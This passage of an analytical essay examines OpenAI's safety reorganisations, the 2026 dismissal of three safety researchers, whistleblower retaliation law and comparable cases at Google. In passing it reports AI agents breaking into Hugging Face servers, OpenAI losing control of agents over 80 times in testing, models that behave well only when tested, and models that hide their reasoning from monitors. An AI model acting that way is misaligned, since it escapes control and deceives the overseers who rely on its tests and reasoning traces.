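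OpenAI's response to those failures is relevant to the power to delay. It paused access to the model, built new tests, began monitoring whole runs of work and then restored limited access. In August it paused part of the work on Astra after its evaluators could not rule out a critical danger, and it later shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The August pause is the hardest fact for the critics to explain, because it came after the merger with research and the reported end of Preparedness, and it followed the kind of test result that Preparedness existed to produce. The Next Web was otherwise suspicious of the timing but accepted that something inside OpenAI could still stop a model.

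A sceptic can answer that almost any organisation would have been careful that month, because the company had just broken into someone else's servers and regulators and members of Congress were watching. OpenAI has not said who made the August decision to pause. The pause is good evidence that the new structure works if safety staff recommended it and Altman agreed, but if Altman wanted it anyway, it shows only that he was worried.

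OpenAI's published framework did not give these teams a veto, so no reorganisation could have taken one away. They could still lose influence, which depends on how often leaders follow their advice when doing so means giving something up. Mądry's former colleague thought that influence had left with him in 2024. The Safety Advisory Group's membership would be one clue to its strength, but the 2025 framework did not name the members. Agarwal's departure is also weak evidence, because the chair serves for one year and she took over in early 2025, so she should have handed on the role before she left.

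### What OpenAI still publishes

Published evaluations are the one measure that outsiders can check without insiders' help, and here the critics' case is weakest. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. It had also released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, weeks before publishing the matching safety report, in which it did call the product a frontier model. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed that the company's 2025 framework quietly dropped an earlier promise to test versions of its models specially trained to do better in risky fields such as bioengineering. All of these gaps date from the first four months of 2025.

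OpenAI continued to publish safety work after the July reorganisations. Its *Safety* page lists an update on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 7 October 2026 and an addendum to the Astra safety report, for GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October. On 29 October, OpenAI published an account of how it detects misaligned models. If the reorganisations had severely weakened the teams that test models and write up the results, some of this work would probably have stopped or been late.

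But OpenAI could publish many safety reports while putting less into each one. An addendum may rest on fewer new tests than a full report, and OpenAI's rules allow lighter testing for an updated model. David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches and left the company after three and a half years, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. In an essay in The Atlantic in October 2026, he wrote that OpenAI, going from launch to launch, "is failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed", as quoted in Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*.

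Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* describes Robinson's main target as "iterative deployment", OpenAI's policy of releasing systems in steps and learning from what goes wrong. He thought that fixing problems only as they emerge guarantees some failures. He did not complain that the reports were false or that a team had disappeared, but he warned that a model may recognise a test and behave well only during it, so an honest report can reassure readers about a dangerous model. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Both could be right if the models are becoming dangerous faster than the practices are improving.

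The appointment of new safety leaders is also evidence that safety work did not shrink, but it is weaker evidence than the reports. OpenAI replaced Mądry with Candela, hired Scandinaro from a competitor and put Jain in Heidecke's place. A company that wanted no safety work would be unlikely to make these appointments. Jain's appointment in July was interim, though by August the spokesperson was calling her "our head of safety". Her post is also one level further from the chief executive than if she reported directly to Chen.

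The evidence supports a narrower claim than critics usually make. Long-range research on controlling very advanced AI probably did shrink in 2024, since many of the people doing it left and those who stayed had been short of chips. Testing time per release probably fell too, at least until the pauses of 2026. There is no good evidence yet that the changes of 2026 reduced safety work, and monitoring clearly grew after the break-in. It is quite possible that OpenAI now does more safety work in total than in 2023 but less of the kind that Superalignment was set up to do.

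### The figures that would settle it

OpenAI could answer most of these questions with records it ought to have already. The simplest is a twice-yearly count of safety staff by type of work, using the same definitions each time. The count would have to include people who work on safety part of the time as fractions. Otherwise, 40 engineers who each spend a tenth of their time on safety would count as 40 safety staff rather than four. It should also show joiners and leavers separately, because the total can stay steady even if everyone with experience leaves.

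OpenAI would only need to report the computing power it uses for safety research as a percentage. It has good commercial reasons to keep its total capacity secret, but saying, for example, that long-range safety research used 3% of all research compute last quarter would not reveal the total. It would need to report monitoring separately, because otherwise the extra monitoring that comes with running more agents would look like more safety research. The company would also have to say what became of its four-year promise from 2023, which ends in July 2027.

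Each safety report could give the date evaluators received the version customers would get, the release date and the number of working days people spent on the tests. It could also list the tests that evaluators planned but did not run. Readers could then see whether automation replaced human work or the work was not done.

Evidence of safety staff's influence is harder to publish. A useful record would list each time they recommended a delay or a stronger safeguard, what leaders decided, and how long they took. Some entries would expose a weakness that attackers could use, so OpenAI might publish only totals, for example that leaders accepted 11 of 14 recommendations in a year. A year with no recommendations would be a bad sign, because it would suggest that staff had either found nothing wrong in several launches or stopped making recommendations.

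Outsiders would need some way to check these totals. In November 2026 OpenAI began letting four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, work on its premises, and the protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include discussions with employees. The four organisations could compare a published total with the records behind it and ask a few evaluators whether it matches what they remember. The first phase covers models, safeguards and monitoring, so OpenAI would have to add staffing and budgets. It would also have to open records going back to at least mid-2023, because figures that start in late 2026 could only show the effect of the next reorganisation.

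## Whether dismissed safety researchers were punished for dissent

Records of staff and computing power can show whether a company does less safety work, but not why it dismissed a particular person. In the best-known cases, an employee had objected to something, the company gave a different reason for the dismissal, and outsiders have not seen enough evidence to tell which one led to it. US courts have a standard way of breaking such disputes into parts, which is useful even for cases that never reach court because people arguing about them in public tend to skip some of the parts.

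### How a court tests for retaliation

An employee who sues for retaliation generally has to prove that they made a report the law protects, that the employer knew about it, that the employer harmed them, and that the report helped cause the harm.

Employees usually find it hardest to prove that they were dismissed because of their report. Some laws require them to prove that they would have kept the job if they had kept quiet. Many whistleblower laws require only that the report was a "contributing factor", which means that it played some part in the decision, perhaps alongside good reasons. If the employee proves this, the employer must show by clear and convincing evidence, not just a plausible explanation, that it would have acted the same way without the report.

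Under California's general whistleblower law, a fired employee can win even if the employer's stated reason was real, as long as the employee's report contributed to the decision and the employer cannot show that it would have fired the employee anyway. The state's Supreme Court confirmed this in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022). Wallen Lawson, who sold paint for PPG, said his supervisor had told him to mix slow-selling paint in the wrong shade so that PPG would not have to buy back unsold stock from a retailer. Lawson reported this, and PPG later fired him, citing poor sales. The court ruled that he did not have to prove that the sales figures were a false excuse.

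In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the US Supreme Court ruled that an employee suing under a federal law with the same standard need not prove that the employer wanted revenge. A manager who bears no grudge can still break the law by dismissing someone they have found awkward to work with since that person complained. But in 2025 an appeals court set aside the jury's award to Trevor Murray, the employee in that case, because the trial judge had defined "contributing factor" too loosely for the jury.

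For the AI researchers, knowledge and harm are mostly easy to establish, but a protected report is harder. California's general law covers reports of something the employee reasonably believes to be illegal. A warning that a new kind of model will be harder to monitor may describe a grave danger without describing a broken law. A company could therefore punish someone for dissent and win in court, though newer laws on AI whistleblowers fill part of this gap.

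The other difficulty is showing that the dissent led to the dismissal, and people often rely too much on dates to do this. Suppose a safety researcher raises a concern at the start of every month. If the company dismisses them for any reason, it will do so within 31 days of a concern. Retaliation would produce that short interval, but in this researcher's case a dismissal unrelated to the dissent would too.

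Courts treat timing with similar caution. In *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), the Supreme Court held that it is not evidence of retaliation when an employer goes ahead with something it was already considering. California gives timing more weight. For some claims, its law presumes retaliation if the employer acts within 90 days of the protected report, but the employer can rebut this. Timing is more informative if the employee complained only once and managers began treating them differently right afterwards.

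### What the three OpenAI researchers were arguing for

In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni co-led a paper which argued that AI companies should preserve chain-of-thought monitoring. Jasmine Wang was a co-author, as were leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Korbak, Balesni and Wang all later worked at OpenAI on safety and on making models follow human intentions.

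Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries The Wall Street Journal's account, reports that in the summer of 2026 employees of several AI companies were discussing models that could reason for longer while writing down fewer of their steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal that companies should not build such models. Balesni posted a link to it in a company chat channel with about two dozen members, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He said he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also said that OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing the proposal with him.

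Korbak was in a different dispute, over how much METR should see when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Mia Glaese, who runs research and safety, wanted to ensure that outsiders could not view OpenAI's intellectual property. Korbak told colleagues he worried that METR would get too little access. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the agents' logs, so Korbak's job now included talking to him. They used OpenAI's own chat system and Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

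Wang campaigned for slower AI development. In July she signed an open letter on the subject, along with more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies.

The dismissed researchers had voiced their dissent publicly. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* collects some of their posts. Balesni had written that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. These posts establish that OpenAI knew about the dissent, which supports the claim that it punished the researchers for it, but they also suggest that OpenAI had tolerated the dissent, which weakens that claim.

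### The leak inquiry and the dismissals

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's new model, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused", though he also worried about a race to build models that nobody can monitor. Within weeks an OpenAI official told staff that the company was investigating a leak.

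OpenAI's security team then called in several employees, including these three, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see their Signal chats with him. The investigators found that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages, which delete automatically after a set time. A week later, around the start of October, OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at the same hour and fired them.

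Korbak, Balesni and Wang each describe a different reason for their dismissal. Korbak said OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, and he told The Wall Street Journal that the company referred to "unsanctioned channels". Balesni said he was told on his exit call that he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked company secrets. Wang said OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to that inbox for work and had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access. She said that in September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once.

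The three responded on 8 October by publishing a joint letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They denied being the source for The Information's article and said they had coordinated with board members and top executives on their outside contacts, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside assessors, keep its models' reasoning readable, and let its researchers go on talking to independent experts. They also wanted written rules for such contacts, but did not ask for their jobs back.

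OpenAI published its reply on 9 October, and The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026) gives the full text. OpenAI's research leaders wrote that a thorough investigation had found clear violations of the rules on sensitive information, but they did not describe the violations. They also wrote that the breach of trust went "beyond what's outlined in the letter". They agreed with the letter's recommendations and denied that OpenAI had ever dismissed anyone for raising a concern.

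### The two accounts compared

| Disputed point | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account | What nobody has published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing secrets | They mishandled sensitive information more than once, and not only with the outside evaluator | They never gave confidential information to anyone outside | Which information, who received it and when |
| The article on Astra | OpenAI opened an inquiry; Balesni says its investigators suspected Greenblatt | They were not the source; Greenblatt also denies it | Any finding on who the source was |
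| Talking to METR and Greenblatt | OpenAI had not approved Signal, but this was not the only reason | Korbak's job was to talk to METR; Balesni had permission to talk to Greenblatt | The permissions, and the rules in force that summer |
| Disappearing messages | Balesni and Korbak say leaders cited them as a reason | Korbak calls them basic security practice | The deleted messages |
| The executive's email | A spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem | Wang says OpenAI named repeated access as the reason | The email logs, her request to lose access and her report of the mistake |
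| Safety advocacy | It played no part | It was the real reason | What the people who made the decision wrote to one another |

OpenAI's account is stronger than many of its critics acknowledge. The inquiry began with a newspaper story about the design of a model, one of an AI company's most valuable secrets. Anthropic gives METR employee-like access to its systems but excludes model architectures because it thinks they are likely to leak. Any company investigating a leak about monitoring would look first at people who worked on monitoring and talked to outsiders. An investigator also cannot rule anything out when messages have disappeared, though this means the employee has no way to prove innocence.

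Wang's case is the weakest part of that account. If the spokeswoman was right that access to the inbox was not the problem, OpenAI either gave Wang the wrong reason or was objecting to something she did with the email, and it has not said which. Korbak's case is also odd, because OpenAI had assigned him to work with METR and he spoke to Greenblatt in that role. An employer can object to how someone does a job, but would normally name the rule they broke.

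According to KJZZ, OpenAI says the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator. The company may be withholding details of a serious offence for the employees' sake, or the claim may be too vague to refute. Balesni has invited OpenAI to put any specific concerns to the three of them in writing, and predicted that it would not.

Both accounts could also be partly true. If ten employees had used Signal to talk to outsiders and OpenAI dismissed only the three who had complained the most, the violations would be real, but the dissent would still have contributed to the dismissals. OpenAI would then have to show that it would have fired these three even if they had never complained, which would be difficult because it kept the other seven.

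The test might apply unusually to Korbak because OpenAI's stated ground for dismissing him was how he talked to METR, an outside body, about a safety incident. If a court counted those conversations as protected reports, OpenAI would itself have admitted the link between them and his dismissal. But whistleblower laws mostly protect reports to managers or the government, not to outside bodies like METR. Korbak would do better to rely on his complaints to colleagues about METR's access.

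### What has happened since

No court or government agency has published a finding on the dismissals, and none of the three is known to have sued OpenAI or reached a settlement with it. The main official inquiry is a letter that 20 House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October, as reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why this was grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and set a deadline of 13 November. A letter from members of the minority party has no legal force, so OpenAI could decline to answer.

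Citing The New York Times, the House Democrats also wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that tests had to move fast so that models could ship on time. This is evidence that OpenAI's managers overruled safety concerns, but not that they punished the employees who raised them. If those two employees still have their jobs and duties, that would count in the company's favour.

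California sued OpenAI on 16 November over its cyber incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on unfair competition and public nuisance law, not employment law, but it could still help the researchers indirectly. The attorney general says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. An employee who claims protection has to show a reasonable belief in what they reported, and a figure like that would make it look very reasonable to believe that monitoring was failing. The figure is not evidence of why OpenAI fired anyone. The company says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

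### Gebru and Mitchell at Google

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team together. In 2020 Gebru co-wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they learn from text. In November a manager told her to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. Gebru replied that she would take her name off if Google met certain conditions, such as telling her who had reviewed the paper, and that otherwise she would arrange a date to leave. She also wrote to a group of colleagues, criticising Google's record on diversity and urging them to stop putting effort into diversity work.

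On 2 December 2020 Google told Gebru by email that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, because parts of her message to the group were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Gebru says she had not resigned and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that the paper had ignored relevant research and that Google's reviewers should have had two weeks but received it only a day before the deadline. Colleagues who defended her said Google had rarely enforced the two-week rule. If they were right, Google held her to a rule it rarely enforced against others, which is stronger evidence than the dates.

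Mitchell publicly criticised Google's treatment of Gebru and used a program to search her own work email for evidence of discrimination. Google locked her account in January 2021 and fired her on 19 February. It said she had broken its code of conduct and security rules, and had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. As in the later OpenAI case, the conduct that the company called a security breach was connected to the dissent. Employees who suspect retaliation often want to copy documents, and companies can usually forbid it. Whether the law excuses the copying depends on what the employee took and why.

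Google internally reviewed Gebru's departure and changed some of its procedures for departing employees, but did not publish the findings.

### Aschenbrenner and Izmailov at OpenAI

In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* says the firings followed an internal investigation, but that it was unclear what the two had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner was on the Superalignment team, and Izmailov had spent time on it before moving to work on reasoning.

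In a June 2024 podcast interview, Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo in 2023 arguing that OpenAI was badly protected against foreign spies. He said he sent it to some board members after a security incident, and the company's HR department gave him a formal warning for doing so. He said the alleged leak was a document about preparing for AGI, which he had checked for secrets and sent to three outside researchers for comments. According to him, OpenAI objected to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He also said someone told him outright that he was being fired, rather than warned again, because of the security memo.

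If his account is accurate, it is close to direct evidence, which none of the other researchers claims to have. But it rests on his own recollection. thezvi pointed out in *OpenAI #8* that OpenAI had not responded more than a week later. In July 2024 a spokeswoman told The New York Times that the company appreciated his concerns, that they had not led to his dismissal, and that it disagreed with his description of its security.

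A third possible explanation, which has little to do with leaks or safety, is that Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had tried to remove Altman a few months earlier. About 95% of OpenAI's staff signed a letter demanding Altman's return, but Aschenbrenner apparently did not, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Izmailov's dismissal slightly favours OpenAI's version, because he is not known to have complained about security.

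### The executive who opposed an adult mode

Ryan Beiermeister was OpenAI's vice-president for product policy, and her team wrote rules on how people may use its products. Altman announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for verified adults. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that Beiermeister had told colleagues she opposed the plan. She worried about the effect on users, and doubted that OpenAI could keep the content away from teenagers or reliably block material that sexualised children.

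OpenAI fired her in early January 2026, after a leave of absence, saying she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex. She called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

The ground given for her dismissal was a colleague's complaint, whereas the other dismissed OpenAI employees were accused of mishandling information. OpenAI would have had to investigate a real complaint whatever she thought of the adult mode. But if the complaint was weak and managers found it convenient, confidentiality would hide that too.

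| Case | Concern raised | Ground the company gave | Interval | Written reasons | Independent finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gebru, Google, December 2020 | Harms of language models; diversity at Google | Acceptance of her resignation; her message to colleagues | About two weeks after the dispute over the paper began | Yes, by email | None; Google did not publish its own review |
| Mitchell, Google, February 2021 | Google's treatment of Gebru | Breaches of conduct and security rules | About 11 weeks after Gebru's departure | Google gave its reasons to the press | None |
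| Aschenbrenner, OpenAI, April 2024 | Weak protection against spies | Leaking information | Months | None public; he describes an earlier formal warning | None |
| Beiermeister, OpenAI, January 2026 | Erotic content and its risk to minors | Sex discrimination | Not public | Not public | None |
| Korbak, OpenAI, autumn 2026 | Readable reasoning; METR's access | Mishandling sensitive information | Weeks to months; his complaints were continuing | None, he says | None |
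| Balesni, OpenAI, autumn 2026 | Models that hide their reasoning | Mishandling sensitive information | About one to two months after his August proposal | None, he says | None |
| Wang, OpenAI, autumn 2026 | The pace of AI development | Mishandling sensitive information | About two to three months after the July letter | None, she says | None |

### How often companies punish whistleblowers

Since the evidence on each case is thin, it would help to know how often companies retaliate in general. The best-known figure comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), a study by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales of 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought about 17% of the cases to light, more than auditors or the main financial regulator did. Among the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had been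 fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly as a result.

The 82% figure cannot be read as the chance that a dismissed safety researcher was retaliated against. The sample is small, since even 17% of all 216 cases would be only about 37, and the figure covers only those with a named employee. The sample also includes only frauds that became public, so it probably leaves out employees whose managers listened and fixed the problem, as well as those who lost their jobs and kept quiet. People who have already been fired have less to lose by giving their names, so counting only named employees probably raises the figure further. The employees alleged the harm themselves, and Dyck, Morse and Zingales did not judge whether each claim was true.

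Official decisions give a very different number. Richard Moberly, a law professor, examined more than 700 decisions from the first three years of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law that protects employees who report financial fraud. In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), he found that only 3.6% of employees won at the first stage, although the law uses the contributing-factor standard. Many lost on technical points, such as whether the law covered their employer or the subject of their complaint, so the real rate of retaliation is very likely higher than 3.6%. The two studies mainly show that the measured rate depends heavily on which employees are counted and who decides whether they suffered retaliation.

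A more useful figure would compare outspoken safety staff with quiet ones in the same company. Suppose OpenAI had 200 safety staff, 40 of them outspoken, and dismissed three. If it had picked them at random, the chance that all three were outspoken would be about 0.75% (40/200 × 39/199 × 38/198). That low figure depends on the dismissals being three separate decisions. But the three researchers worked on related problems, two of them were in touch with the same outsider, and they came under suspicion in the same inquiry. If that inquiry in effect led to a single decision, the chance is closer to 20%. Outspoken researchers also talk to outsiders more, which gives them more opportunities to break a rule about doing so.

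### The effect on the people who stay

A dismissal can frighten colleagues whatever the reason for it. If OpenAI had excellent reasons but kept them secret, its remaining researchers would have learned that three people who worked with outside safety groups lost their jobs on the same afternoon, and they would not know how to avoid being dismissed themselves. This could harm safety work as much as a deliberate attempt to silence the three would.

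The cost to each person can be large. If an employee would lose $2 million in shares on dismissal and thinks that one conversation with an outside group carries a 1% risk of being fired, the conversation has an expected cost of $20,000, and most people would find a reason to put it off.

OpenAI wants its employees to be wary of leaking secrets, and some of that fear is legitimate. The harm comes from unclear limits, because people who don't know exactly what is forbidden also avoid things that are allowed. The three researchers made this point in their letter, asking for written rules so that "no one has to guess". They also argued that their conduct had been normal at OpenAI until the week they were dismissed.

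Korbak said colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand and he has an interest in the dispute, but he is also someone a frightened colleague would talk to. thezvi quotes two former employees, Pamela Mishkin, who thought the firings would discourage any dissent, and Girish Sastry, who said OpenAI had a habit of giving vague explanations and waiting for people to forget. Current employees said almost nothing in public. They may have been afraid, but they may also have trusted the company or wanted to respect their former colleagues' privacy. OpenAI's research leaders replied that staff argue about safety every day and that the company forgives mistakes made in good faith.

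The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR, but METR was one of the four organisations it admitted in November. Some of that fear may remain because of the terms. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The rule may well protect secrets, but someone who wants to report a manager would have to let the company know first. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that all three dismissed researchers regard the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise.

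Google's case is a little more informative because more time has passed. More than 2,000 of its employees signed a protest over Gebru's departure, so many people were not too scared to speak. Yet several colleagues left over the following 14 months, including Samy Bengio, who had been Gebru's manager, and Alex Hanna, who joined the research institute Gebru had founded. Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had introduced an extra review for papers on sensitive topics and had asked some authors to strike a positive tone. The review began before Gebru left, so her dismissal did not cause it, but it suggests that researchers there had more than one reason to be careful about what they wrote.

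OpenAI could measure the effect on its own staff. Employees can report suspected violations of its safety framework, so the company should know how many reports it received in the three months before October and the three months after. A sharp fall would be worrying, especially as the company was dealing with more incidents in that period. An anonymous survey by an outside organisation would be even better, because some people who are too frightened to report a concern will say so in a survey.

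### What would settle each case

For the three OpenAI researchers, the most useful evidence is how the company treated the other employees its security team questioned in the same inquiry. If some of them had also used Signal with outsiders, had no record of dissent and kept their jobs, OpenAI's explanation would be much harder to believe. If the company also dismissed quiet employees for similar conduct, or questioned other outspoken ones and cleared them, the claim of retaliation would be much weaker. The written policy on outside contacts would show whether Korbak and Balesni broke a rule that existed at the time. The dates when Wang asked to lose access and when she reported the email should be easy to find. A judge would most want the messages in which OpenAI's managers decided to dismiss the three researchers, and the date someone first suggested it.

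In Gebru's case, Google's records of other papers would show how often authors missed the two-week deadline and what happened to them. She and Google agree on much of the rest and disagree mainly about whether her offer to leave counted as a resignation. Mitchell's case depends on which files she moved and whether Google had punished others for moving similar ones.

Aschenbrenner's case should be the simplest to resolve. OpenAI presumably has the document he shared, the formal warning and notes from the last meeting. If the notes confirm that the security memo was why he was dismissed rather than warned, the most important part of his account is true, even if he also leaked something. Beiermeister's case depends on when her colleague complained, who investigated the complaint, and whether OpenAI had dismissed other executives after similar findings.

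Companies rarely release internal records about a dismissal unless a court orders them to. Devin Kim, the engineer who says xAI fired him for questioning Grok's safety, has sued, so his lawyers can ask the court to order xAI to produce its internal messages. But most employment lawsuits settle, often confidentially, and the messages then stay private.

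## Whether safety staff change more by staying, by leaving or through outside evaluators

A safety researcher who thinks their company is heading for an accident can keep arguing inside it, resign and say why, or help outside evaluators check the company's work. Keeping safety staff is worthwhile only if they change what a company does, so it matters which of these routes has changed anything.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people who are unhappy with an organisation can stay and complain in the hope of changing it, which he called voice, or leave, which he called exit. He began by asking why the Nigerian railways stayed bad even though lorries were taking their customers. The customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained the loudest, were the first to switch, so the railways were left with those who put up with bad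 service.

Hirschman thought that complaints are more effective when the person making them can credibly threaten to leave. But leaving doesn't protect someone from a harm that affects everyone. A customer who stops buying stale bread no longer has to eat it, whereas a researcher who quits an AI company can still be affected by what its models do. That is a reason to stay and argue, or to leave publicly and keep arguing from outside.

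People who stay can also lose their influence. Hirschman drew on an essay by James Thomson, a former US official, about colleagues who doubted the Vietnam War. The government gave the doubters a recognised role as in-house critics, listened to them politely and carried on with the war. A safety researcher who asks for more time before every launch can end up in the same position, and may take years to notice.

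### What stopped work in 2026

OpenAI stopped or slowed work several times in the second half of 2026 after its own staff or their tools found something wrong. In August it suspended a large training run over cyber risks and paused part of the work on Astra. In September it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. That autumn it also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after alignment tests.

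The staff's findings, the accidents and outside pressure came at about the same time, and each could explain these decisions. Comparing OpenAI's actions before and after the Hugging Face break-in helps to separate these explanations. Before the break-in, executives reportedly overruled two employees who had warned about poor monitoring, and the on-call staff let a run continue after the alert of 27 June. Afterwards, OpenAI accepted the cost of much more monitoring, and an alert in September led to the 11-day halt. The earlier warnings were similar, but by September an accident had happened and people outside the company knew about it.

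So OpenAI's safety staff could apparently say what was wrong but could not get executives to fund a fix until after the break-in. They were still needed then, because executives who have just had an accident know they must act but need people who understand the monitoring to tell them what to do. The September alert came quickly because somebody had already built the system that raised it.

The shelved release is better evidence of internal influence. No customer had used GPT-6.1 Astra, so user complaints can't explain the decision, and without the tests OpenAI would have had little reason to hold back this model. The company also gave up a launch. But another accident would have been far more damaging that autumn than in the spring, so the same results might not have stopped a launch in a quieter year. In April 2025 OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts,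 although those doubts were impressions, which are easier to dismiss than a failed test.

It is much harder to credit safety staff with Anthropic's decision to move about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic gave up new features those engineers could have built, and better security can protect a model's weights from theft, but an engineer who prevents outages isn't checking a model for danger. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, which gave it commercial reasons to improve security, reliability and privacy. An outsider can't tell from the number of engineers alone whether safety staff asked for the move, customers complained or managers feared an attack.

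The public also hears about an unrepresentative sample of objections, including some that succeeded and some that failed shortly before an accident. If leaders overrule an objection and the launch goes well, the person who objected has little reason to publicise it, and the company has even less.

### Three resignations

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter saying "the world is in peril". WSFL-TV reported that he also described how hard it was to make sure an organisation's principles guided its actions. Later that month Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training if safety fell behind. His departure didn't prevent that change and is unlikely to have caused it, since the company had probably been preparing it for some time. His complaint was too general for anyone to check whether Anthropic acted on it. Zoë Hitzig,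 a researcher who left OpenAI the same week as Sharma, made a more specific objection. She thought advertising in ChatGPT would give the company a reason to make people depend on the chatbot, and outsiders can at least watch for that.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, days after METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in came out. The report had shocked him, according to Hindustan Times. He left with a widely shared warning that some AI researchers saw a meaningful chance of their products wiping out humanity. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman then both endorsed "pacing" AI development. Coxon probably added to the pressure on them, but nobody can say how much, because more than a thousand employees of AI companies had already asked for slower development in July, and the break-in had alarmed many people who had never heard of him.

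A company can also endorse a slower pace without slowing down. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, Scripps News reported. The data ran from mid-August to late October, and a comparison with the previous year can't show whether the company slowed down after Amodei's essay of 12 September. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November, but that was nearly three months after Coxon left, and much else had happened in between.

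David Robinson, who had led the writing of 12 safety reports, left OpenAI's Safety Systems team in late September. His complaint was more precise than Sharma's or Coxon's because he objected mainly to a specific policy, iterative deployment, which relies on learning from failures after release. He also blamed the company's "unimpeded optimism" for making things dangerous (Geo News, 2026). OpenAI said it was expanding its work with independent evaluators and strengthening its monitoring of models in training. But Altman had promised embedded evaluators on 12 September, before Robinson left, and the extra monitoring dated from the summer. Neither measure addresses his objection to iterative deployment.

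Outsiders can't trace any decision to the three resignations. All three drew attention to the danger, but the companies lost a head of safeguards research, a researcher willing to speak up, and the person who knew the most about how OpenAI had written its safety reports. Robinson's successor can't learn from the 12 reports which tests the team argued about and left out.

The Nigerian railways illustrate the risk that the people most likely to object will be the ones who leave. Suppose that five people in a safety team of 20 regularly raise objections, and three of them resign. The team has lost 15% of its people but 60% of its objectors, and later launches will meet less resistance even if the company fills every vacancy.

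When safety staff leave one company, another may benefit from their work. Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024, went on to do similar research at Anthropic. But people who leave lose access immediately, and their knowledge goes out of date. Four months after Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he could only estimate how many of its safety staff remained.

A threat to leave can achieve more than a resignation, as Hirschman expected. In November 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's staff, who had been offered jobs at Microsoft, threatened to quit unless the board brought Altman back. The board gave way within days. But the staff were supporting the chief executive against his board, and the dispute wasn't about a safety test. A safety team that threatened to walk out over a launch would be far smaller, and the chief executive would probably oppose it.

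### Why employees may be a poor safeguard

One argument for relying on outside evaluators is that safety staff depend on the AI company that employs them. The company decides what they earn, what they may see and whether they keep their jobs. Many also own shares that may be worth more if releases go ahead. Because they have promised confidentiality, the public rarely learns when managers overrule them.

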